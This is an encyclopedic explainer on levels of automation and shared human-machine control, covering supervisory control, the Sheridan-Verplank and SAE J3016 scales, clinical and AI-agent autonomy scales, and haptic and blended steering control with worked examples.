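# Levels of Automation and Shared Human Control in Autonomous Systems

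## Automation, autonomy and the role of the operator

A level of automation is a rank on a scale of how much of a decision or action a machine takes over from a person. Shared human control, loosely defined, covers every arrangement in which a person and a machine both have some control over the same job. The two subjects are linked because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. In an airliner, the autopilot may hold the course while the pilots plan the descent. In a nuclear power plant, an electronic safeguard system responds to the most extreme faults, and the control room staff must then take over. Someone has to decide where the machine's part of the work ends and what the person should do meanwhile.

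Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have examined this question for about half a century. Much of their early material came from aircraft, industrial plants and remotely operated vehicles. They turned to cars later, and to cloud software and AI agents after that.

In November 2025 BMW announced that it had obtained approval, under a UN regulation on driver assistance, for its Motorway Assistant, which steers the car on motorways. According to BMW Group's *Smart, Safe, Symbiotic* (2025), drivers can take their hands off the wheel for longer periods at up to 130 km/h, but they must stay alert and ready. Because the driver still supervises the car, he or she is an *operator*, a person who directs, supervises or can take over from an automated system while it runs. A passenger in the back seat and the engineer who wrote the steering software are not operators.

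### Automation and autonomy

*Automation* means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to carry out. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined it roughly this way in 1997, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) starts from the same definition. It helps to add "or could carry out", because some machines do jobs that nobody did by hand first, such as software that moves work between thousands of servers. The definition also covers simple machines like dishwashers.

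*Autonomy* is a system's ability to pursue a goal without outside intervention, including in situations its designers did not specify. The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) distinguishes this from traditional automation, which needs little or no operator involvement but can perform only the specific actions its designers gave it. According to the report, an autonomous system can carry out a high-level command in circumstances that nobody fully anticipated. It can operate for long periods with little or no communication and compensate for its own failures.

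The Air Force scientists described autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation" at one end of a spectrum of control, rather than as a separate kind of machine. Every item in their definition is a matter of degree. A system can cope with more or less uncertainty and go a longer or shorter time without help, so there is no obvious point at which automation stops and autonomy begins.

Suppose the first version of the motorway car can hold a lane on a dry, straight road with clear markings. The engineers then extend it to handle rain, then curves, then lane changes. Each addition is more automation and leaves fewer situations in which the car needs a person. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system that can change lanes, overtake, merge and take exits on approved roads at up to 85 mph. It would be hard to say which of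 those abilities turned an automated car into an autonomous one.

"Autonomy" can refer to how many situations a system can handle or to how little say people have while it runs. A system can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. F-16 fighters carry a system that continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and gives control back to the pilot with the wings level. The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist lists this sort of ground-collision recovery among its examples of automation, and later uses the F-16 system as its example of full autonomy. The first label makes sense because the system does one narrow task that its designers specified in advance. The second makes sense because, on the Air Force's account, the system does this without guidance from the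 pilot and without giving the pilot a way to intervene.

(Distance is a separate matter again. A pilot on the ground can steer a drone by hand, and software can fly an aircraft that has a pilot sitting in it.)

The *operating domain* of an automated system is the set of conditions in which its designers meant it to work. The car industry usually calls this the "operational design domain", or ODD, and has an international standard for describing it, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The draft rules required a manufacturer to describe the domain, including geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's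 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

According to BMW's announcement, its system works only on motorways and at speeds up to 130 km/h, among other limits. On a village street, a person has to drive the car. The highest level on the industry's scale requires an unlimited domain, which means the car can drive itself anywhere.

### Undersea robots and the supervisor

The modern form of the question goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere were learning to work underwater from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and usually arms that a person controls remotely.

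The engineers had three options for deep underwater work, and each had drawbacks. Human divers were close to the maximum depth they could reach, and deep work put their lives at risk. Fully autonomous robots were appealing, but nobody knew how to build one that could handle jobs that differed every time. Controlling a robot arm by hand from the surface was possible but clumsy, because the water was often murky, signals were delayed, and the arm was far less dexterous than a human hand. A compromise looked more practical, in which a modest computer would handle short stretches of the work and a person would keep the planning and higher-level decisions.

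For example, an operator and a computer could share the task of taking a nut off a bolt. The operator guides the gripper onto the nut and starts a stored program. The computer closes the gripper, turns it half a turn and pulls. If it measures a strong resisting force, the nut must still be on the thread, so the computer moves the gripper back, lets go and repeats the cycle. If the resistance is weak, the nut is free, and control of the arm returns to the operator. The operator doesn't have to command any of the turns, but chooses the nut and can stop the program at any moment.

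This arrangement, in which the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes, is called *supervisory control*. The 1978 study also contained a ten-level scale of automation, which became better known than the robots. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gave a stricter definition of supervisory control, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop.

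A control loop is a cycle of sensing the state of the world, comparing it with a goal, acting, and sensing the result. Closing the loop means completing that cycle. In the motorway car, a camera detects the lane markings, the computer turns the wheels slightly, and the camera detects the markings again, all without input from the driver. The car therefore fits the strict sense of supervisory control, in which the computer acts on feedback itself. Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only turns a person's commands into detailed movements, or raw data into a readable display.

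The name comes from office life. A supervisor gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then condense what happened into a summary for the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy broke the human side of this into five steps, and all five have a counterpart in the car:

- **Plan.** The driver picks a route and decides whether to use the system on it.
- **Instruct.** The driver sets a speed and switches the system on.
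- **Monitor.** The driver watches the road and the display, and perhaps lowers the speed a little.
- **Intervene.** The driver takes the wheel when the car heads for the wrong side of a traffic cone.
- **Learn.** Next time, the driver switches the system off before the roadworks.

Supervisory control can be much simpler than this. A lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors from closing is also exercising it. In each case, the person's work comes in bursts and involves more thinking than moving the controls.

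### In, on and out of the loop

Supervising is one of several positions an operator can occupy. Writers on automation usually describe them by reference to the loop:

| Position | What the person does | In the motorway car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the task | Controls everything directly | The driver steers by hand |
| In the loop | Approves each action before the machine carries it out | The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it |
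| On the loop | Watches, with the power to intervene | The car steers, and the driver watches the road |
| Out of the loop | Neither approves nor watches | The car steers, and the driver is reading |

Terms vary between fields, and "in the loop" causes the most confusion. In debates about weapons and AI, it generally has the meaning in the table, where the system acts only after a person approves. Driving researchers use it differently. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines drivers as in the loop when they physically control the vehicle and monitor the driving situation, which corresponds to the first row of the table rather than the second. Its definition of "on the loop" matches the table, since the driver has given up physical control but still monitors the situation.

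Their "out of the loop" includes both the driver who has given up steering and monitoring and the driver who holds the wheel but has stopped paying attention. They also treat the positions as regions on a continuum. For example, a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel and feels its forces while the car steers is still partly in the steering loop.

Whether a driver is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant. Driving has at least three, which Merat and colleagues distinguish by timescale. Steering and braking need corrections within fractions of a second to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and finding the way takes minutes to hours. A BMW driver with both hands in the air has left steering and braking to the car, but still decides where it is going.

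Operators may not take up the role the designer intended. The car industry's standard scale, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, defines its levels by the role that the design expects of the person. A driver who falls asleep in the BMW therefore doesn't change the car's level and is still nominally on the loop.

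A system can also be designed to let the driver be out of the loop. In December 2024, Mercedes-Benz received approval for a faster version of its DRIVE PILOT on German motorways, at up to 95 km/h according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). The company describes the system as conditionally automated. Drivers of such systems don't have to supervise but must be able to respond when the car requests a takeover. The BMW also steers itself, but its driver must supervise the whole time.

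### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Good monitoring requires *situation awareness*, not just looking at the road. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* came out. A person with situation awareness perceives what matters in the surroundings, understands what it means, and anticipates what will happen next.

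De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a driver passing a parked sports car. The driver sees that the car's front wheel has turned (perception), realises that the car might pull out (comprehension) and expects to have to brake (projection). Each part depends on the one before, so a driver who never saw the wheel can't work out what it meant. A driver can also see the wheel and still not realise that the car might pull out.

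Automation gives the driver more to be aware of, because the car's own systems become part of the situation. The driver of the motorway car needs to know that the lane markings are fading, that the steering depends on them, and that the car may therefore begin to drift in a few seconds. A driver could understand the traffic very well and still miss the risk of drifting.

Supervisors who lack this awareness are slow to notice, diagnose and correct faults, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In the car with the fading markings, the driver may first notice the drift when the tyres touch the edge line, and then take some time to work out whether the system has switched itself off or misread the road before steering back. A driver who had been steering all along would probably have needed only a small correction.

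The position in the table describes where the person stands, while the problem of the same name is a loss of performance that can follow from it. The problem matters only if someone still has to step in. If a car has no driver and needs none, a crash is a failure of the car, not of a person who was slow to take over.

### Two senses of "shared control"

People often use "shared control" for any system in which the automation is imperfect and a person still has a vital part to play. De Winter and colleagues complain that even experts do this. In this broad sense, nearly every system described so far has shared control, including the undersea arm and both cars. *Joint control* is a better name for any arrangement in which a person and a machine both hold some control.

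*Shared control* can then keep the narrow sense that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, in which a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. In *traded control*, they do the same task at different times and hand it back and forth. Steering is shared when a car's steering wheel nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers. The BMW with its driver's hands off the wheel has joint control, but its steering is traded.

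## Scales that rank how much is automated

Supervisory control can give a person a lot of say over a decision or very little. For example, a car might wait for its driver to confirm every lane change, or it might change lanes and notify the driver afterwards. Levels of automation are an attempt to rank these arrangements.

### Ten levels for a single decision

The best-known list comes from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea study. It covers one decision at a time, such as whether to change lanes now. In paraphrase, the levels are:

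| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands over a decision to carry out | Finds the options, picks one and starts it |
| 2 | Lists the options | Picks one and starts it |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Picks one, perhaps a different one, and starts it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
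| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the person stops it in time | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Gets the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | May hear about it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May hear about it |

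At levels 1 to 4 the person starts every action, and the computer's help ranges from none to suggesting a single option. The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where the person goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. If the driver does nothing, a car at level 5 stays in its lane, but a car at level 6 changes lanes. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out.

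The list joins several rankings end to end, first of who comes up with the options, then of who has to consent, and finally of who is told. The steps aren't equal in size, and near the top even their order is doubtful, because a driver who never asks would be told nothing at level 8 but might well be told something at level 9.

Most readers know the list in a shorter form, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helped to spread. The 1978 table had columns for both the person's functions and the computer's, described with a few verbs such as "request", "select", "approve" and "tell". The short form keeps only the computer's functions. For example, it includes the computer suggesting an action but leaves out the person judging that suggestion, so the person seems to disappear as the levels rise. This is a fair criticism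 of the short form but a weak reason to abandon levels, since anyone can restore the missing column.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Most of the ten levels concern choosing an action, but machines can also do other parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

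A car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it automates the four stages to different degrees. Its sensors find the gap in the next lane and its computer works out whether the gap is big enough, so the first two stages are automatic. The third stage, choosing whether to change lanes, is at level 5 because the driver has to approve. The car then steers itself across, so the last stage is automatic. Calling the whole car "level 5" would describe only the third stage.

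Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They recommended that designers first consider how a given type and level of automation would affect the performance of the people using it, then weigh other criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work and can give them new things to coordinate, rather than just taking work away.

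A profile of four levels is more informative than a single number, but it is harder to compare with another profile. Researchers who wanted to pool experiments on very different machines needed some way to say that one machine had more automation than another. Their answer was the *degree of automation*, an ordinal measure, which means that it gives an order but no distances. It rests on three postulates, each with everything else held equal:

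1. A higher level at a given stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation than the same level at an earlier stage.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with more automated stages are more automation.

Suppose a hospital is comparing three systems, and scores each stage 0 for manual, 1 for partly automated and 2 for fully automated:

| System | Acquire | Analyse | Choose | Carry out |
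| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward monitor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment adviser | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic diagnostician | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The ward monitor measures pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and lists possible diagnoses for a doctor to weigh. The treatment adviser does the same and also recommends a treatment, which the doctor can reject. It has a higher degree of automation than the ward monitor because it scores higher at one stage and no lower at the others.

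The automatic diagnostician makes a diagnosis by itself and leaves the treatment entirely to the doctor. The postulates also rank it as more automated than the ward monitor, but they don't rank it against the treatment adviser, because it automates an earlier stage more fully and the adviser automates a later one.

Adding up the scores gives 4 for each system, but this tie depends on the numbers chosen for the three levels. The scores only record an order, so the hospital could just as well have used 0, 1 and 3, which would put the diagnostician ahead by 6 to 5, or 0, 2 and 3, which would put the adviser ahead by 7 to 6. Ranking the two systems requires knowing how much a step of automated diagnosis is worth in steps of automated treatment, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that. The researchers who pooled the experiments, mainly to see whether people cope worse with failures as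 the degree of automation rises, avoided this problem only because none of those experiments compared such a pair.

The second postulate is also questionable. Taken literally, it gives an electric tin opener, which automates only the carrying out, a higher degree of automation than a program that reads X-rays, which automates only the analysis. Few people would accept that ranking. The postulate works tolerably well in experiments because machines that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too.

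### The six levels for cars

The scale that most people have heard of is SAE's standard for cars, known by its number, J3016. The edition of April 2021 SAE still sells as the current one, although the twin text that SAE publishes with the International Organization for Standardization is due for revision. It has six levels:

- **Level 0.** The person drives. The car may give warnings or step in for a moment.
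- **Level 1.** The system steers or controls the speed, but not both.
- **Level 2.** The system does both, and the driver supervises.
- **Level 3.** The system drives, and a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4.** The system drives within its operating domain and doesn't depend on a person to take over there.
- **Level 5.** The system does the same with no limits on the domain.

The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who has to deal with a failure. BMW's Motorway Assistant fits Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it, while Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT fits Level 3.

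J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the village. It also leaves out systems that intervene only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, because they don't change the driver's role. By that reasoning, a road version of the F-16's ground-collision system would also be left out, even though it would take full control from the driver while it acted.

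This exclusion confuses even specialists. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how people use and misunderstand the levels, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) count lane keeping assistance as Level 1, although SAE's text excludes it by name as a momentary intervention. Kim and colleagues seem to mean a system that keeps the car centred all the time, which would be Level 1.

Buyers are even more confused. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The middle levels don't give ordinary drivers a clear idea of what they have to do, but they aren't the only cause of the confusion. Advertising and news reports also contributed, and SAE wrote the standard for experts.

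Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed describing automation to the public with three modes instead of numbered levels. In assisted driving, the driver is fully responsible. In automated driving, the car is responsible until it prompts the driver to take over again. In autonomous driving, the driver doesn't have to do anything. The modes leave out some engineering detail, such as the difference between Levels 1 and 2, but drivers probably don't need that distinction because they have to watch the road in both cases.

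J3016 also may not be a ranking. According to Kim and colleagues, the standard describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", which would make the numbers only names, like the numbers of bus routes. Almost everyone still uses them as a ranking, which is understandable because the scale runs from "no driving automation" to "full driving automation".

### A scale for clinics

In medicine, the central question is usually whether a clinician has to authorise an action. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a five-level scale on 24 November 2026 that ranks AI systems mainly by this. A drug dose can illustrate the levels:

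- **A0, informational support.** The system displays the patient's kidney results.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends a lower dose.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares the order for the lower dose, and the order goes out once a clinician has authorised it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It lowers the dose itself, within set limits, and nobody has to authorise that particular change.
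- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the dosing over time and adapts as the patient's condition changes.

At A2, unlike at A1, the system has produced something that can take effect with one click, so Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A system that gives the doctor ten minutes to object before it changes the dose would presumably belong at A3, since silence isn't explicit authorisation. On the ten-level scale, that system would be at level 6, just above the level where the system waits for approval.

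A level on this scale applies to one action in one task within a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. This is useful for designs that no single level would describe. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes an AI that would act alone on some patient cases and only support the clinician on others, according to set criteria.

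Liu and Liu stress that moving up the scale is not required, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. Similarly, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the best level as dependent on the clinical, ethical and safety context. Liu and Liu illustrate their scale with real and hypothetical systems, but it is still unknown whether two hospitals would assign the same level to the same system, and they call for independent tests of how well people agree when they use it.

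### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as browsing the web or running code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role of the user:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
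- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent needs the user only to approve certain risky steps.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can only monitor.

("Operator" is narrower here than in human factors research, where someone who merely supervises a machine is an operator too.)

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. At level 3, the user can comment on the plan, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit the agent's output or take over the work.

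The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Autonomy here means how little say people have while a system runs, not how many situations it can handle. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator can have a lot if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

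To interpret a rating such as "level 3", a reader needs to know which scale it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes a scale with a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues put the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3, because their labels describe the user, while the other scale's labels describe the AI. Another scale in the compendium puts a system that can do a single automated task at level 1 and one that can do a range of them at level 2. An agent could therefore move up that scale by learning a new task while its user supervised it exactly as before.

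The scales for cars, clinics and agents differ in what they rank:

| Scale | What it ranks | An important boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | Who drives, who watches and who takes over after a failure | Level 2 to 3: the driver no longer has to watch the road |
| Liu and Liu | Who can execute an action, and whether a person authorises it in each case | A2 to A3: nobody has to authorise the particular action |
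| Feng and colleagues | How the user takes part | Level 2 to 3: the user may lose the ability to take over |

None of the three scales covers who is to blame when something goes wrong. A Level 3 driver who must take over after a failure may or may not be legally liable for the crash. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends describing a system on four dimensions so that a single label doesn't hide who is responsible. One dimension covers who sets the goals, who can override the system and who remains accountable, separately from what the robot and the AI can do.

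### Does more automation mean less control?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to having a single axis in the first place. If one line runs from human control to computer automation, a designer can only add automation by giving up control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who admits that the same line appeared in his own textbook, treats the two as separate axes:

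| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts |
| **Low human control** | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman argues that designers should often aim for both high automation and high human control, especially for complex, poorly understood tasks. Airbags need high automation and little human control because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. He also warns that too much automation can be deadly, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had no training in overriding a flight control system that the manual didn't describe. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why jet engines have a lock that prevents pilots from reversing the thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

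He is right that a machine can do more while a person controls more, but for a single decision, more automation does mean less human control. A driver who can only veto a lane change has less control over it than a driver whose approval the car needs. The surgical robot avoids this trade-off because it and the surgeon do different parts of the job. The robot steadies the cut, and the surgeon decides where it goes. The four-stage model can already describe this as high automation in carrying out the action and very low automation in choosing it.

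Shneiderman acknowledges the four stages but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems uncharitable, since designers who follow the model are supposed to judge automation first by its effects on people. The two axes are a useful reminder to look for designs like the surgical robot, but they are no better than levels for measurement because they have no units for either control or automation.

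### What a level doesn't tell a designer

A team that decides to build a level 5 system still has to design most of it, including what the machine shows before it asks for approval, how long it waits for an answer, and what happens if the person wants something slightly different. Shneiderman quotes a 2012 judgment by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap.

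Sheridan replies that he and Verplank did not offer the 1978 levels as design guidance. According to his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. This is a good defence of the original list, but it doesn't cover the four-stage model, which Sheridan also helped to write and which was presented as an aid to designers.

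Several airlines started out with rigid levels of automation in their cockpit policies but later dropped them, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration working group cited by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines dropped the levels because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. The revised policies let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

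Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience at a 2014 workshop. A speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger went through two sets of levels and asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody did.

When Jamieson and Skraaning were planning how crews would work in highly automated nuclear plants, they found nothing in the research on levels of automation to help with two decisions. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with a single system that represented them all. The other was whether one crew member should handle the exchanges with the automation or the whole crew should share them.

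Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed interdependence analysis as an alternative. The designer breaks a job into small parts and asks who can do each one, how reliably, and who else could help. Their example is a robot walking over uneven ground. Suppose the robot can plan a series of footsteps but sometimes picks a bad spot. The operator can recognise the bad spot on a camera image but couldn't balance the robot by hand.

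In the best solution, the robot and the operator both choose the footsteps. The robot displays its planned footsteps before it moves, the operator shifts the one that looks wrong, and the robot walks. Asking which of them should choose would miss this solution. The analysis shows that the interface must let the operator see the planned steps in advance and move a single step without redoing the whole plan. Throughout, the method checks whether each side can observe, predict and direct the other. A level such as "the computer suggests and the human approves" would apply equally to a much worse interface that only let the operator accept or reject the entire plan.

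This method takes a lot of work, because the designer has to go through every part of every task. The result also doesn't rank anything, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which robots need a licence. Shneiderman also dislikes levels, but he rejects the idea behind this method that computers can be teammates or "co-active partners". Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, takes a middle position and accepts AI as a collaborator as long as people lead and keep the final authority. The footstep display would be a good idea under any of these views.

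David Kaber, a human factors researcher who has worked on levels of automation for many years, has defended them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argues that levels are useful and that researchers shouldn't discard the best thing they have to offer designers until they have a replacement. He would rather develop finer levels that predict human performance better.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model isn't useful if its predictions are poor. Only four of the 18 experiments in the main review of the evidence, they note, used participants who weren't students. They concede that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but argue that a nuclear control room is different. They seem to have the better argument about complex workplaces. A designer without a reliable guide is still better off knowing that than relying on a poor one.

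### Where levels still help

Regulators need to say which machines a rule covers, not work out how to build an interface as designers do, so a rough boundary that everyone recognises is very useful to them. SAE lists helping to set the scope of rules among the purposes of J3016. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), the global rules of June 2026 apply to "automated driving systems", which is SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5. If the rules use the term in the same sense, they cover systems like DRIVE PILOT but not the Motorway Assistant.

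Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating an AI agent's level of autonomy, so that other developers and other agents could anticipate its behavior. Companies can also use levels to decide which agents need the closest checks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) puts every agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5 in the highest of three risk tiers. An agent at a low level, where the user directs every action, also goes in the highest tier if, for example, its actions are irreversible.

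Levels also help researchers compare designs of the same system by keeping the task fixed, changing only how much of it the computer does, and measuring the effect. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) did this with a computer task in which people controlled a changing situation. Earlier studies had mostly given each task either to the person or to the machine, so they couldn't show whether an intermediate level would keep people more involved.

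## Sharing a task and taking turns at it

Two cars at the same SAE level can give their drivers quite different jobs, because one may trade steering with its driver, as BMW's does, while another shares it. Sheridan and Verplank defined the difference by timing alone. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, came across so many conflicting uses of "shared control" that they proposed a stricter definition. It has four conditions:

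1. The person and the machine act at the same time.
2. Both take part in a full cycle of perceiving and acting.
3. The task is dynamic, so the situation keeps changing while they work.
4. Under ideal circumstances, either of them could do the task alone.

Traded control doesn't meet the first condition, because one side waits while the other works. The shared task can be a decision as well as a physical action. Someone who drives a wheelchair with brain signals can share decisions with it, such as where to turn, as long as the wheelchair displays the selected turn early enough for the person to overrule it.

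### Hard cases

A warning light helps the driver notice when the car drifts, but the driver alone decides what to do and does it, so this isn't shared control.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is harder to classify because the definition only works for one control at a time. If the driver steers by hand while the system is on, the driver and the machine control the car at the same time but do different tasks. The driver has traded away the speed and kept the steering. If the car also nudges the wheel, the steering becomes shared and the speed is still traded. If the accelerator pedal also pushed back against the foot as the gap to the next car shrank, both would be shared.

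Some military aircraft are so unstable that only a computer can make the rapid corrections that keep them in the air. The pilot and the computer act together, but the pilot couldn't do the computer's part, so Abbink and colleagues exclude this case under the fourth condition. But they include exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, which also help people do things that their bodies can't do unaided. The distinction depends heavily on the words "under ideal circumstances", and a powered leg for someone who can't walk seems to fit both the included and the excluded cases.

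Automatic emergency braking is the hardest case to classify. De Winter and colleagues list it as traded control because the car takes the brakes from the driver. But it engages only at the last moment, for example when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and no driver relies on it for ordinary braking. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, likewise separates systems that take over briefly to prevent an accident from those in which control regularly passes between human and machine. Emergency braking is traded control by timing alone, but it doesn't make the driver a supervisor.

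### Feeling the machine through the wheel

In *haptic shared control*, the person and the machine both apply force to the same control, and each can feel the other's push. In a car, the software calculates a steering angle and a motor turns the wheel towards it, with a torque proportional to the gap:

torque = k × (machine's angle − actual angle of the wheel)

The constant k is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose it is 0.2 newton-metres per degree. The driver holds the wheel at +10° to pass an obstacle on the right, but the software's angle is −5°, which would pass it on the left. The gap is 15°, so the motor pulls left with 3 newton-metres, roughly the pull of a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging from the rim. The car goes right if the driver pushes back hard enough to keep the wheel at +10°, but if the driver lets go, the wheel moves to −5° and the car goes left.

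Most drivers would do something in between. If their arms act like a spring with stiffness h that pulls the wheel towards +10°, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

angle = (h × 10° − k × 5°) / (h + k)

If the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel settles at +2.5°, which may steer the car straight into the obstacle. If the arms are 14 times as stiff as the motor, it settles at +9°. The driver can therefore change the outcome by tensing up, and feels the disagreement before the car moves off course. Abbink and colleagues make such feedback a rule for designing shared control. They say each side should directly perceive how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting to see where the vehicle goes.

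Surgeons have used both arrangements for milling bone. The ROBODOC system cut the bone to fit a joint implant by itself, while the surgeon watched and could abort. With the later RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and feels resistance only when it starts to leave the planned area.

### Averaging two commands

Many machines have no mechanical link through which a person could feel a push. A robot arm that someone steers with a joystick from another room is one example. Designers can instead combine the two commands in software, which is called *input blending*:

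u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

Here u is the command the machine carries out, and a is the machine's share of it, from 0 for full human control to 1 for full automation. Roboticists often call this blending "shared autonomy". *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) places continuous blending at the most fluid end of the range of arrangements.

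The average of two good commands can be a bad command. If the person steers +10° to avoid the same obstacle and the machine steers −5°, either command alone would miss it. But when a is 0.6, the combined command is 0.4 × 10° + 0.6 × (−5°) = +1°, which is nearly straight at the obstacle.

Changing the weight doesn't help much. If the vehicle needs to turn at least 4° either way to get past, every value of a between 0.4 and about 0.93 leads to a crash. The person could compensate by steering harder, but would first have to notice that something was wrong, and at a = 0.6 would have to steer 17.5° to turn the vehicle 4°. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: the set of safe commands has a hole in it, and a mixture of two safe commands can fall in the hole.

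Blending also leaves final control with the software. Abbink and colleagues point out that blending hides what the machine is doing unless the designer adds feedback, and that drivers may need a long time to adapt if the link between the steering wheel and the road wheels keeps changing.

### Keeping the average away from the obstacle

One remedy is for the machine to infer the person's goal and pursue it too. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses a standard method for this, in which the software keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it with every movement the person makes. Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for a cup or a bottle, and both are equally likely at first. The person moves the joystick in a direction that is three times as likely if they want the cup, which raises the cup's probability to 75%. A second such movement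 raises it to 90%. The robot weights its own movements towards each object by these probabilities, and its share of the blend with the person's input depends on how certain the prediction is.

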